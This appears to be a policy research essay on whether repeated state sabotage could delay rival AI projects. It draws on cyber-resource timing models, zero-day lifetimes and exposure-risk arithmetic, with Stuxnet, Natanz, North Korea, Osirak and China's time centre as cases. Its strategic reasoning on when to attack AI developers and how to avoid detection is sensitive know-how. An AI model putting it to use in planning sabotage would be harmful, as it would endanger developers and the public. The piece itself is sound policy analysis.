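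The most useful parallel is probably that activity moved to other services. The booters that returned after December attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than before, but the total number of attacks recovered. The two largest services had survived both waves, and new ones opened. An attacker might similarly do lasting damage to one AI company while that company's chips, staff and customers moved to another.

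### When to use a cyber resource

A campaign also uses up the attacker's means of getting in. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, modelled the choice between using a cyber resource now and saving it. By a resource they mean some way of exploiting a weakness in a particular target's computers. It has two important properties:

- Stealth (*S*) is the probability that the resource will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
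- Persistence (*P*) is the probability that it will still work if the attacker does not use it.

The attacker knows what is at stake today, but about the future knows only how likely different stakes are. The best policy is to set a threshold and use the resource whenever the stakes reach it. Let *p* be the chance that they do in any period, *G* the average gain when they do, and *w* the value today of one unit of gain in the next period. The value *V* of owning the resource is then:

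*V* = *p*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *p*)*wPV*

The first term covers periods in which the attacker uses the resource and may keep it. The second covers periods of waiting, when somebody may find and fix the weakness anyway. Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = *pG* / [1 − *wP* + *pw*(*P* − *S*)]

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with the roll of a die, so the stakes each year are equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 6. They set *w* at 0.9. If *P* is 0.8 and *S* is 0.4, always using the resource is worth 5.47. Using it only when the stakes are 3 or higher is worth 5.77, the most of any policy, and using it only when they are 6 is worth 2.94. If *S* rises to 0.8, using the resource makes it no less likely to survive, so the attacker should use it every time. The same is true if *P* is very low, because the resource will soon be worthless anyway.

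It is better to wait before using a resource when it would last if left alone but not if used, and when a few rare occasions matter far more than the rest. If the stakes never change, the best policy is to use it "as soon and as long as possible".

When a saboteur of AI projects should attack depends on which weeks of delay matter most. If every week is worth the same, the attacker should strike now and keep striking. If the last weeks before a dangerous capability matter most, it should save its best resources for then, but the early part of the campaign will be weak, and it may not recognise those last weeks when they come.

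Stealth also determines how many resources a campaign needs. A visible outage shows the rival where to look, so *S* is probably low. If *S* is treated as the chance that a resource survives each use, a value of 0.4 means each resource lasts for 1.7 uses on average. The 17 successes a year needed to halt one project would then use up about ten resources, and the 69 needed for four projects about 42. With *S* at 0.8, each resource would last for five uses on average, and one project would take three or four resources a year. Hidden faults let resources last longer, though many of them do little damage.

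In one of their cases, China stopped exporting rare earths in 2010 during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. China then controlled 97 per cent of the world's rare-earth exports, and Japan released the captain within three days. Afterwards Japan, the United States and others invested in production elsewhere. Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China had used up a valuable source of pressure in a minor dispute. But when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, some foreign manufacturers still ran short. A victim may know its exact weakness and still need many years to fix it, so learning does not always make *r* small.

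Axelrod and Iliev acknowledge that their model leaves out how the target responds to the attacker's overall behaviour. In a campaign, one attack may lead the rival to search all its systems and find weaknesses the attacker was saving. The remaining weaknesses would then be less likely to stay usable, which would give the attacker a reason to use them quickly. But if attacks come too close together, their effects overlap, so two three-week outages that start at the same time stop work for only three weeks.

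### How long unknown flaws last

The persistence of a resource depends partly on how long the flaw behind it stays secret. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about. According to SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017), the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied more than 200 of them and found an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. A quarter lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5. Slides in Black Hat's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) report that others independently found 5.7 per cent of the same flaws a year, but note that this figure depends heavily on the interval chosen.

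Taken alone, that rate implies a persistence of about 0.94. An attacker with ten such flaws would lose about one every two years, so it could wait. But Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset was small and perhaps unusual. The dataset also showed how often flaws became public, but a government also worries about a rival finding them in secret. RAND later studied a different dataset and found that flaws in two kinds of IT infrastructure lasted an average of 1,115 and 1,078 days, or about three years, which was longer than flaws in other kinds of software.

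AI has since made flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic gave large American organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model far better than its predecessors at finding and exploiting flaws, so that they could check their own and open-source software. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared these organisations with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not use the model. Those with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others, and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4 per cent, although the number exploited did not change.

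Despite that last result, governments may have lost flaws they were keeping in reserve. When a company fixes such a flaw, it appears in the public record only as one that nobody exploited, so government stockpiles could have shrunk without any sign of it in Mosk's data. Mosk also observed when companies issued fixes, but not when users installed them.

The restriction on access may help American attackers more than Chinese ones, because Chinese software has probably been checked less thoroughly than American software. The difference may be smaller than this suggests, because independent researchers turned to code that the new model had not checked. Researchers who had previously worked only on code from the firms with access reported 57 per cent fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many elsewhere.

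Flaws may also lose their value faster once somebody has used them. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw before a public fix existed, starting with only a rough idea of what it was about. A victim with similar tools might need only a few traces of an attack to find the flaw behind it, and outsiders could find it too and use it against others. So far, attackers seem to have used such discoveries less than defenders have. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, cites a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck who thinks AI currently helps people find flaws more than exploit them.

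Finding flaws faster does not by itself protect an organisation if known flaws pile up faster than it can deal with them. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, argues that the time of the people who review and release fixes is becoming the scarce resource, especially for open-source software. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which new flaws keep appearing and repair capacity is limited.

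A rival that was slow to fix flaws would give a saboteur a steady supply of ways in, no matter how many flaws it found. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) finds that when AI speeds up attack and defence by the same factor, the number of unpatched flaws settles at the same level as before, although flaws appear and get patched faster. If only the attackers speed up, the backlog grows sharply. An attacker facing an equally well-equipped rival would thus have about as many openings as today but less time to use each one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is uncertain whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and that the answer will probably depend partly on who gets access to the best models.

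### When the rival's research speeds up

AI would also let a rival do more between attacks. If it makes research ten times faster, the project that had 26 ordinary weeks of work left can finish in 2.6 weeks. An attacker who disrupts the project for three weeks out of every 12 leaves it nine clear weeks between attacks, so it finishes in the first gap.

In these conditions, the longest gap between successful attacks matters more than the rival's average speed. In the earlier example, attacks came every three weeks and one in five failed, which stretched the work to 130 weeks. If research is ten times faster, a single failed attack gives the rival enough time to finish the project. On average, four attacks succeed before the first failure, so the rival would finish after about 15 weeks.

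To hold the rival to the pace of ordinary research, the attacker would have to keep it idle nine tenths of the time. If each disruption lasted three weeks, the next would have to begin just over two days after the rival resumed work.

Once AI is doing most of the rival's research, each successful disruption would also be worth more to an attacker who is racing the rival. If the attacker's own AI is equally fast and keeps running, a three-week delay gives it time to do research that would ordinarily take 30 weeks. The attacker therefore has a reason to save its best resources until AI is doing most of the rival's research.

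By then, the rival's AI may also be helping with repairs. If it shortened each stoppage from three weeks to three days, a complete halt would take about 122 successful attacks a year instead of 17. Damaged hardware would be an exception, because faster software engineering would not make replacement chips arrive sooner. The attacker's AI might allow more frequent attacks, but it would have to find openings faster than the rival's AI closed them.

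## Repeated sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme and North Korea's missiles

No government is known to have run a sabotage campaign against a rival's AI project, so the closest evidence comes from weapons programmes. The best documented case is Iran's nuclear programme, which attackers have targeted with malicious software, explosives and air strikes since about 2007. For most of that time, international inspectors counted its centrifuges and measured its uranium every few months.

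Many of the attacks targeted gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power stations need uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90 per cent. The same machines can produce both, so the United States and Israel wanted to slow a programme that Iran described as peaceful.

### The Stuxnet campaign

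According to *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025), the Bush administration thought another use of force was politically impossible after the invasion of Iraq. Diplomacy might fail, and might not satisfy Israel, which was pressing to bomb Iran's main enrichment plant at Natanz. Bush asked for a third option, and in 2006 the United States and Israel began a secret cyber operation called Olympic Games, which produced the Stuxnet worm. The operation was therefore meant to restrain Israel as well as slow Iran's programme, and a short delay might have been enough to hold Israel back.

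Stuxnet came in several versions. According to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), somebody submitted the earliest known version to a virus-checking website in 2007, but nobody recognised it. It was designed to damage centrifuges by raising the gas pressure inside them. Versions from June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010 instead changed the speed of the rotors. This attack was much simpler, and the attackers took less trouble to hide it. Langner thinks they had by then become more interested in testing a new kind of weapon than in delaying Iran. He is guessing from the design of the code, but his account points to a risk that the people running any long campaign may develop aims of their own.

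The Langner Group, Langner's consultancy, concluded in December 2010 that the attack was meant to work "slowly and incrementally" rather than wreck the plant in one go. In the best-understood part of the code, each interference lasted less than an hour and the next came about 27 days later, which makes 13 or 14 a year. About that many attacks would keep an AI project at a quarter of its normal speed if each stopped work for three weeks. But the attacks on the plant hardly stopped work at all, and were supposed to make an unreliable machine a little less reliable.

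Iran was used to centrifuges breaking. Its IR-1 centrifuge was a copy of a European design from around 1970, and Iran had never managed to run it well. It compensated by building centrifuges faster than they broke and by installing valves that isolated a failing machine while the rest kept spinning. The constant failures helped to hide the sabotage, but they also meant that Iran already had the spare parts and routines to cope with it.

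### A thousand centrifuges, and more uranium than before

The best-known estimate of the damage is from the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank in Washington. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) drew on quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors counted cascades, which at Natanz were groups of 164 linked centrifuges. In one hall of 18 cascades, 12 were enriching uranium in June 2009, 10 in August and 6 in November. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 of the 18. The paper concluded that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, presumably because they had broken.

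Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 per cent of the centrifuges might fail in a normal year. With 8,692 installed, that would be up to about 220 every three months, so losing 1,000 in a few months was far above the normal rate. The same loss over a full year would have looked almost normal.

The evidence linking Stuxnet to the centrifuge failures was indirect. The motor speeds in its code included the IR-1's normal speed and one close to the speed at which its rotor would fly apart. But Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment the code checked for. They also considered a bad batch of components as the cause, although that would not explain why the centrifuges had run for so long before they failed.

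Even the size of the loss depends on which centrifuges are counted. Glaser (2017), in *Cyberwar on Iran Won't Work. Here's Why*, puts it at a fifth of the centrifuges at Natanz, while the think tank put it at just over a tenth. Both can be right, because about half the installed centrifuges were not enriching uranium at the time.

Uranium production tells a different story. Jones (2011), in *The Pleasures of Self-Deception*, used the same IAEA reports to work out how much low-enriched uranium Iran made each month:

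| Period | Cascades in operation | Output per month |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | 30 | 53 kg |
| Autumn 2009 | 24 | 57 kg |
| First half of 2010 | 23–24 | about 80 kg |
| Autumn 2010 | 29 | 91 kg |

Iran had fewer cascades running but was getting about 75 per cent more from each centrifuge. Jones was disputing press reports that linked Stuxnet to official statements that Iran was still three to five years from a bomb. He calculated that even if output had fallen in line with the number of cascades, Iran would have lost only about four months of production over 18 months of reduced operation.

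Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of damage from Stuxnet "circumstantial and inconclusive". She relied on the IAEA's physical inventories, in which inspectors measure the uranium stock directly, whereas the quarterly figures in between are estimates from operating data. The plant's performance had improved every year. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she accepted that performance might have improved faster without the worm but said there was plainly no setback.

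She also thought the timing was bad. In a passage that the Daily Dot quotes, she wrote that a cyberattack could have gained valuable time if Iran had begun to make weapons-grade material, which it was not about to do in 2009 or 2010. Under Axelrod and Iliev's model, waiting would have been better, because the attacker used a rare resource when the stakes were fairly low.

Barzashka went further and argued that Stuxnet was a net benefit to Iran if it wanted a bomb, because Iran became more careful while the rest of the world believed the programme was crippled and left it to progress quietly. It is plausible that Iran became more careful, but the claim about the rest of the world is harder to accept, because the United Nations, the United States and the European Union all tightened sanctions on Iran between 2010 and 2012.

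In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Jon Lindsay combined the inspection data and the think tank's analyses with studies of the code and press investigations. He thought the worm had at best caused "a temporary slow-down" in enrichment. He was more interested in the attack's cost, and in *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange with Lucas Kello, he pointed out that the Bush administration had reportedly authorised $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That figure covered more than Stuxnet, but left out the expertise and infrastructure the intelligence agencies already had. Iran spent little on defence, and after the worm was discovered it got repairs and advice free from the world's security companies. Lindsay also argued that the need for secrecy had limited the damage, because the attackers could not do anything dramatic without giving themselves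 away.

All these writers used much the same inspection reports. The think tank counted broken machines, while Jones and Barzashka looked at uranium. None of them could observe how much Iran would have produced without the attack, and a rough calculation shows how much any estimate of the attack's effect depends on that amount.

Between late November 2009 and early August 2010, about eight and a half months, Iran made some 680 kg of low-enriched uranium with 23 or 24 cascades. The last column below shows how much sooner Iran would have made that amount with more cascades, assuming each additional one worked as well as those.

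| Cascades running if there had been no Stuxnet | Output per month | Delay that Stuxnet caused |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24, because Iran would have had the same trouble anyway | 80 kg | none |
| 30, as in the spring of 2009 | 102 kg | about 2 months |
| 53, which is every centrifuge installed | 180 kg | about 5 months |

The last row greatly overstates Stuxnet's effect, since Iran had never run nearly that many centrifuges. The calculation leaves out any losses earlier in 2009 and the time engineers spent looking for the fault, so the true delay might be somewhat longer. But the production figures don't support a delay of years. A delay of about two months also fits Glaser's summary of later assessments, which put the delay at months.

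Strategists disagree about how far this result generalises, and Aanonsen contrasts two of them. Lennart Maschmeyer argues that cyber operations trade off speed, intensity and control, so an attacker who improves one usually loses some of the others. Jason Healey accepts the trade-off but thinks this argument gives too little weight to the cumulative effect of repeated operations. He says states have so far avoided riskier attacks because the stakes were too low. Stuxnet was a repeated operation and its cumulative effect was still small, which supports Maschmeyer's argument. But its designers had chosen low intensity, so the case is weaker evidence of what a more reckless attacker could do.

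A defender of the campaign could reply that it killed nobody and that Israel did not bomb Natanz in those years, though it is impossible to tell how much Stuxnet had to do with Israel's restraint. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) argues that sabotage seldom stops a committed nuclear programme by itself but can help other policies to work. Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, and the 2015 nuclear agreement then capped it at 300 kg. Sabotage may have contributed to the agreement by persuading Iran's leaders that they could not cheat successfully, but Glaser notes that Iran offered concessions as early as 2003, when it was running only 164 centrifuges.

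### Explosives at Natanz, 2020 and 2021

The United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits a year later. The next major acts of sabotage were physical. Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges* reports that an explosion and fire at Natanz in July 2020 destroyed about three quarters of a new centrifuge assembly plant. Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains.

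On 11 April 2021 a bomb cut the power to the enrichment halls, damaging thousands of centrifuges as they lost speed. Most observers blamed Israel. In June a drone attack hit a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, that made centrifuge parts. Rovner and colleagues see the use of explosives at the site Stuxnet had attacked as a sign that states still prefer traditional sabotage when they want to destroy something.

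Two intelligence officials told the New York Times that Natanz would need at least nine months to restore production after the April bombing. That is much longer than any reasonable estimate for Stuxnet, but the officials made their estimate within days and may have wanted the operation to look successful. The estimate also covers only one plant. Iran had another enrichment plant at Fordow, deep under a mountain, so nine months measures the downtime at Natanz more than the delay to the nuclear programme.

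Two days after the explosion, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent, and it started within the week. It had never gone above 20 per cent. The higher level mattered more than the number of centrifuges, because each step of enrichment takes less work than the last. A state that has enriched uranium to 20 per cent has done about nine tenths of the work needed for weapons-grade material, and at 60 per cent it has done nearly all of it.

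It is unclear how far the sabotage caused Iran's decision to enrich uranium to 60 per cent. Iran's president, Hassan Rouhani, presented the decision as an answer to the attack, and the timing supports him, but Iran had been moving in this direction for months. After the assassination of its leading nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in November 2020, parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent, which began in January 2021. In February the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, said that Iran might go to 60 per cent if it needed to. Talks on reviving the 2015 agreement had also just begun in Vienna, which gave Iran a reason to improve its bargaining position.

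The April attack most likely determined when Iran took a step it had already prepared, and made that step easier to justify. But Fakhrizadeh's killing was part of the same struggle, so the wider campaign probably influenced the decision more than the explosion alone did.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the war of 2026

By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which by the agency's measure was enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched a little further. Iran had not been enriching uranium to that level before the attack four years earlier, which was supposed to set it back nine months.

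Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear and military sites on 13 June 2025 and killed several nuclear scientists. On 22 June American aircraft and missiles struck Natanz, Fordow and the nuclear complex at Isfahan. President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the enrichment sites. A leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had set the nuclear programme back by only months, and the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, thought Iran could have some centrifuges enriching uranium again within months.

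These estimates differ partly because rebuilding an industrial enrichment plant would take years, while making a single bomb from material Iran already had would need a few cascades in a hidden workshop, if Iran could still get to the material. Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA in July, and in November the agency said it could no longer verify the stock. The bombing had damaged the programme far more than any earlier attack, but it had also ended the inspections that would have shown the extent of the damage.

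On 28 February 2026, eight months after the June 2025 strikes, the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. Neither government was acting as if those strikes had settled the problem of Iranian enrichment, though the war had wider aims and so does not prove that the strikes had failed.

In late 2026 the outside world knows more about the state of Iran's nuclear buildings than about its uranium. Bombs have hit every enrichment plant that Iran had declared and was operating. How near Iran is to a weapon depends mainly on what has happened to its 440 kg of enriched uranium. After the June strikes, Western officials believed some of it was buried in tunnels at Isfahan. A stock that size would fit in a few dozen containers small enough to move by car or lorry, and damaging centrifuges does not reduce it.

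### North Korea's missile failures

The other often-cited case, North Korea, is much less certain. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the country's missile programme. Soon after the order, many missiles exploded, veered off course or fell into the sea. The newspaper highlighted the Musudan, a missile with enough range to threaten the American base on Guam. It had failed in 88 per cent of its tests, compared with 13 per cent for the Soviet missile it was based on.

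The 88 per cent failure rate comes from seven failures in eight launches between April and October 2016. If each launch had a 13 per cent chance of failing, seven or more failures would happen about four times in a million, so something was clearly wrong with the Musudan. But the Soviet figure of 13 per cent is for a mature missile that its own designers had built and tested, while North Korea was adapting the design and launching again within weeks of each failure. If the chance of failure was 70 per cent, seven or more failures in eight would happen about a quarter of the time without any sabotage. The launches were also not independent, because a flaw in the engine would have affected every one.

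The newspaper also reported that sceptics blamed the failures on bad manufacturing and incompetence. Jeffrey Lewis, who studies North Korea's missiles, said that about three quarters of those the country had launched since Obama's order had worked. The failures were concentrated in new designs, as they would be in any missile programme. But a saboteur might have attacked only the new designs, since those were the ones that worried Washington. Nobody outside the two governments can tell these explanations apart without knowing which missiles the Americans could reach.

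North Korea stopped testing the Musudan and turned to missiles with a different engine. The first of these, the Hwasong-12, apparently failed three times in April 2017 and then flew successfully in May. In July North Korea tested its first intercontinental missile, less than fifteen months after the first Musudan failure, and in November it tested one that could probably reach all of the United States. By 2023 it was flying solid-fuel intercontinental missiles, which crews can launch at shorter notice.

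Even if sabotage caused every Musudan failure, it did not keep North Korea from a more dangerous missile for long. It might even have pushed the engineers to give up a poor design sooner. Customers of the booter websites that police seized similarly moved to other services. An attacker who knows one design well can damage it repeatedly, but the rival wants the capability and may not care much which design provides it.

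### Osirak, the single strike

In 1979 saboteurs, reportedly Israeli, blew up reactor core parts in a French port. The parts were for Osirak, a reactor France was building near Baghdad. France repaired or replaced them, and the project went on. On 7 June 1981, shortly before the reactor was due to start, Israeli aircraft destroyed it, and Iraq never rebuilt it. The air strike is often cited as proof that a single attack can work, although it followed the earlier sabotage.

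A chapter in a Carnegie Endowment volume on cyber conflict argues that the 1981 strike on Iraq's Osirak reactor set back Saddam Hussein's nuclear ambitions without ending them, and that the secret programme that followed moved too slowly to give him a bomb before the Gulf War of 1991. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer judged the strike less favourably in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011). She found from Iraqi sources that Iraq had no dedicated nuclear weapons programme before 1981, and that the reactor was poorly suited to making material for weapons. After the strike, Saddam ordered a covert programme to enrich uranium. This route was harder and slower, and the programme was badly run, but ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to make a weapon.

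Both accounts accept that the strike closed one route and that Iraq then took a slower one. They differ over how determined Saddam would have been if Israel had left the reactor alone. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence is strong because it comes from people inside the programme, but nobody can know what Saddam would have decided later with a working reactor and more trained scientists.

A single attack can provoke as much resolve as a campaign. The very visible strike on Osirak may have changed Iraq's intentions more than several years of Stuxnet changed Iran's, partly because Iran did not know for most of that time that it was under attack. After the attacks, both countries' programmes were deeper underground and harder for outsiders to watch, so an attacker would need better intelligence just to achieve the same result again.

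### How an AI project differs from a centrifuge plant

An outage at a data centre does not remove the models a developer has already saved, just as breaking a centrifuge does not remove the uranium it has already enriched. The AI developer is better off, though, because it can copy a finished model to a dozen places in a day, while Iran had to enrich every kilogram separately and store it somewhere. Iran shipped most of its uranium abroad under the 2015 agreement, but a government that handed over a model could keep a copy, and it would be very hard to check whether it had.

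The hardware is a closer match, because training a leading model takes many thousands of advanced chips, which are about as hard to hide as an enrichment plant. Barnett and Scher think a balance based on sabotage would hold only while projects stay this visible and this easy to disrupt, and they warn that both could change. If developers learned to train dangerous systems on far fewer chips, an attacker would have to find a small, valuable target in an unknown place, as with Iran's uranium since June 2025.

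Stuxnet's designers also had years to study a target that wasn't changing, since the IR-1 was a design from around 1970. They needed the time, according to a brief from Harvard's Belfer Center, because an attacker has to understand a plant's physical process as well as its computers to sabotage it covertly. Much of that knowledge is in engineers' heads, where only human spies can get at it. An attacker who wants to corrupt a training run needs comparable knowledge of how the rival trains its models, and the rival may have changed its chips, software and methods before the attack is ready. However, an attacker with its own AI industry already employs people who do similar work, which would make some of the spying unnecessary.

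A two-month delay hardly mattered to a nuclear programme that had been running for decades, but it might matter in a close AI race, so an operation as modest as Stuxnet could be worth more against an AI project than it was against Natanz. The attacks would have to come much more often, however. Nearly two years passed between the first two known versions of Stuxnet, and an AI project might go through several generations of models in that time.

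Finally, Iran was much weaker than its attackers. Lindsay concluded from Stuxnet that cyberattack slightly increases the power of strong states over weak ones, and is most attractive when the victim is already deterred from serious retaliation. The United States and China are more evenly matched, and each can retaliate by attacking the other's AI projects. Iran had also neglected cheap precautions, and after Siemens stopped selling it industrial controllers, it had to smuggle in any more it needed. An American AI company can buy replacements openly and ask the government for help. China is less exposed than Iran was because it makes chips of its own, but export controls would make its most advanced foreign chips hard to replace.

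## Exposure of the attacker and the attacker's view of the damage

Iran had little reason to retaliate for Stuxnet while it believed its centrifuges were breaking by themselves. An attacker facing a stronger rival has even more to gain from staying hidden. But a rival usually finds out in stages, and each stage costs the attacker something different:

- Noticing a fault costs the attacker least. The rival repairs the damage, and the time it spends looking for the cause may even add to the delay.
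- Recognising the fault as sabotage costs the attacker its way in, and perhaps others it was saving.
- Attributing the attack privately lets the rival retaliate, or quietly feed the intruder false information, without having to convince anyone else.
- Accusing someone publicly can cost the attacker support among its allies and at home. The accuser pays too, because evidence that persuades outsiders also shows the attacker how it got caught.

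The stages can come out of order. A government may suspect its usual enemy before it has found anything wrong, or accuse someone on weak evidence. A victim may recognize sabotage at once from a visible outage, but may never get past the first stage if the fault is hidden. Anyone who gives a figure for the risk of exposure therefore has to state which stage it refers to.

### The risk over a whole campaign

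Let *p* be the chance that one attack exposes the attacker, at whichever stage matters to it. If the attacks are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them unexposed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one exposure is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Risk per attack | 1 attack | 4 attacks | 17 attacks | 69 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 4% | 16% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 58% | 97% |
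| 10% | 10% | 34% | 83% | over 99% |

Halting one project for a year would take seventeen three-week disruptions, and halting four projects would take 69. Failed attempts also count towards *n*, the number of attempts. If one in five fails, seventeen successes take about 21 attempts, and if each attempt carries a 10 per cent risk of exposure (*p*), the total risk rises to 89 per cent. To keep the total risk over seventeen attempts below 10 per cent, the attacker would need a *p* of about 0.6 per cent.

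Real attacks are not independent. If they all use the same tools, a rival that finds the tools once can search its records and identify the earlier attacks. With *p* at 10 per cent and unrelated tools, the rival would expose 1.7 of the seventeen attacks on average. If discovering one attack exposed all seventeen, the average would be about 14.

The attacker's total risk of exposure is lower if the rival may be one that keeps mistaking sabotage for faults. Suppose the rival is equally likely to be one that watches for sabotage and has a 20 per cent chance of catching each attack, or one that blames its own engineers every time. The average risk per attack is 10 per cent, but the total risk over seventeen attacks is 49 per cent, compared with 83 per cent if each attack carried an independent 10 per cent risk. After ten attacks without exposure, the attacker could be about 90 per cent sure that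 the rival was the second kind. That assumes the attacker would know if it had been caught, and a rival that has found an intruder may prefer to keep quiet and watch.

### How Stuxnet came to light

*Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (Sanger, 2012) reports that centrifuges at Natanz began spinning out of control in 2008. American intercepts showed that the Iranians were mystified. No two attacks were exactly alike, and during each one the control room's instruments showed normal operation.

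The Iranians had a general suspicion of sabotage, and the CIA had been slipping faulty parts into their supplies for years. When a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 and searched them all. They fired people, and eventually posted staff inside the plant to radio back what they saw. Their suspicion probably added to the damage, because they were looking in the wrong place.

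Others came close to discovering Stuxnet. Zetter's *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* describes an engineer at an Iranian control-systems company who wrote on an online forum in July 2009 that all the firm's computers had the same fault. The engineer suspected a virus, but scans found nothing. In January 2010, international inspectors realised that Natanz was replacing centrifuges at an extraordinary rate. Zetter's *How Digital Detectives Deciphered Stuxnet, the Most Menacing Malware in History* (2011) points out that the inspectors had no right to ask why, because their job was to track nuclear material.

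A small security company in Belarus found the worm on 17 June 2010 while examining an Iranian customer's computer that kept restarting, not through any investigation of the centrifuges (Zetter 2011). This version had been circulating for at most a year, while the older, stealthier one had gone unrecognized for longer. The attackers' *p* seems to have risen during the campaign, partly because the later versions spread more readily.

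Finding the Stuxnet code did not reveal its purpose. Security experts expected malicious software to steal or alter data, and Langner recalls that for months nobody wanted to believe the target was Iran's nuclear programme. Langner had first proposed the Bushehr nuclear power plant as the target, in a theory he called highly speculative. In October 2010, Schneier (2010), in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus*, saw nothing that pointed to Bushehr.

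In November, Iran's president admitted that software had caused problems in some centrifuges. The head of its atomic energy organisation said that "Westerners" had sent a virus to its nuclear sites more than a year earlier. *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, a teaching case for the Red Cross by D'Ascanio (2015), includes both statements and a think tank's comment that it was unclear when Iran had first learned of the attack. Sanger's article in June 2012, two years after the discovery, was the first to publicly attribute the attack to the United States and Israel in detail.

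Clues in the exposed code also led the security company Symantec to the earlier version from 2007. By then Iran could do little with the information, but a rival still under attack could use such clues to find tools the attacker still relies on.

Within days of learning that the Stuxnet worm had escaped, President Obama asked his advisers, "Should we shut this thing down?" They could not tell him how much the Iranians knew, and he let the attacks continue. Help Net Security's *Researcher offers new perspective on Stuxnet-wielding sabotage program* quotes Langner's argument that exposure ended the operation but showed the world what a superpower's cyberweapons could do. Sanger's account of a tense White House meeting makes it hard to believe that Obama saw the exposure that way.

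### China's accusation over its time centre

In the second case, China's Ministry of State Security publicly accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) on 19 October 2025 of a long operation against the National Time Service Center in Xi'an. The centre maintains Beijing Time, on which China's power, finance, transport and defence systems rely. Outsiders still cannot check most of the accusation.

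CGTN's *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025) gives China's official chronology. The NSA allegedly began stealing data from staff members' phones in March 2022 and entered the centre's computers in April 2023. Between August 2023 and June 2024, it allegedly used 42 tools against the internal networks and tried to plant the means to paralyse a ground-based timing system. China does not allege that the NSA disrupted the time service.

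The ministry's post contained no evidence, as Fortune's *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) noted. Huanqiu's *铁证如山!美方网攻我国授时中心过程公布* carries the technical case, an analysis by China's national computer emergency response team. The team counted more than a thousand attack actions. It based its attribution largely on similarities between one of the tools and DanderSpritz, a known NSA platform. It also linked the thefts from phones to Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that the Russian security company Kaspersky had exposed in 2023.

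If the team is right, shared tools helped expose the attacker, because evidence from an old leak and from another country's victims helped China identify an operation it had not seen before. The team also claimed that repeated exposure had held back the NSA's technical progress, though it had an obvious interest in saying so. But DanderSpritz has been publicly documented since 2017, according to the reference list in Malpedia's *DanderSpritz*, so someone else could have studied and imitated it. Similar code is therefore weaker evidence of NSA involvement than it would have been when only the NSA had the tool.

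China's accusation seems to have done the United States little immediate harm. The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* reported that the NSA would neither confirm nor deny the allegations, and that neither China's allies nor private security companies had backed them. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Narrates Cyber Victimhood*, Chinese commentators still used the accusation to appeal to other countries that resent American power, and one called for a stronger ability to retaliate. China had gone further when it accused Taiwan earlier that year, naming 20 suspects and offering rewards for their arrest.

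The accusation came sixteen months after the alleged attacks ended. Neither Chinese account gives the date investigators found the intruders, so the investigators may have known about them for most of that time. An attacker therefore cannot take a rival's silence as a sign that the attack has not been detected.

The case also shows that an attacker can be exposed before it sabotages anything. By China's account, the NSA spent more than a year intruding on staff phones and internal networks before it targeted the timing system. A saboteur of AI projects would need similar preparation, and every preparatory intrusion adds to *n*.

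### How long intruders stay hidden

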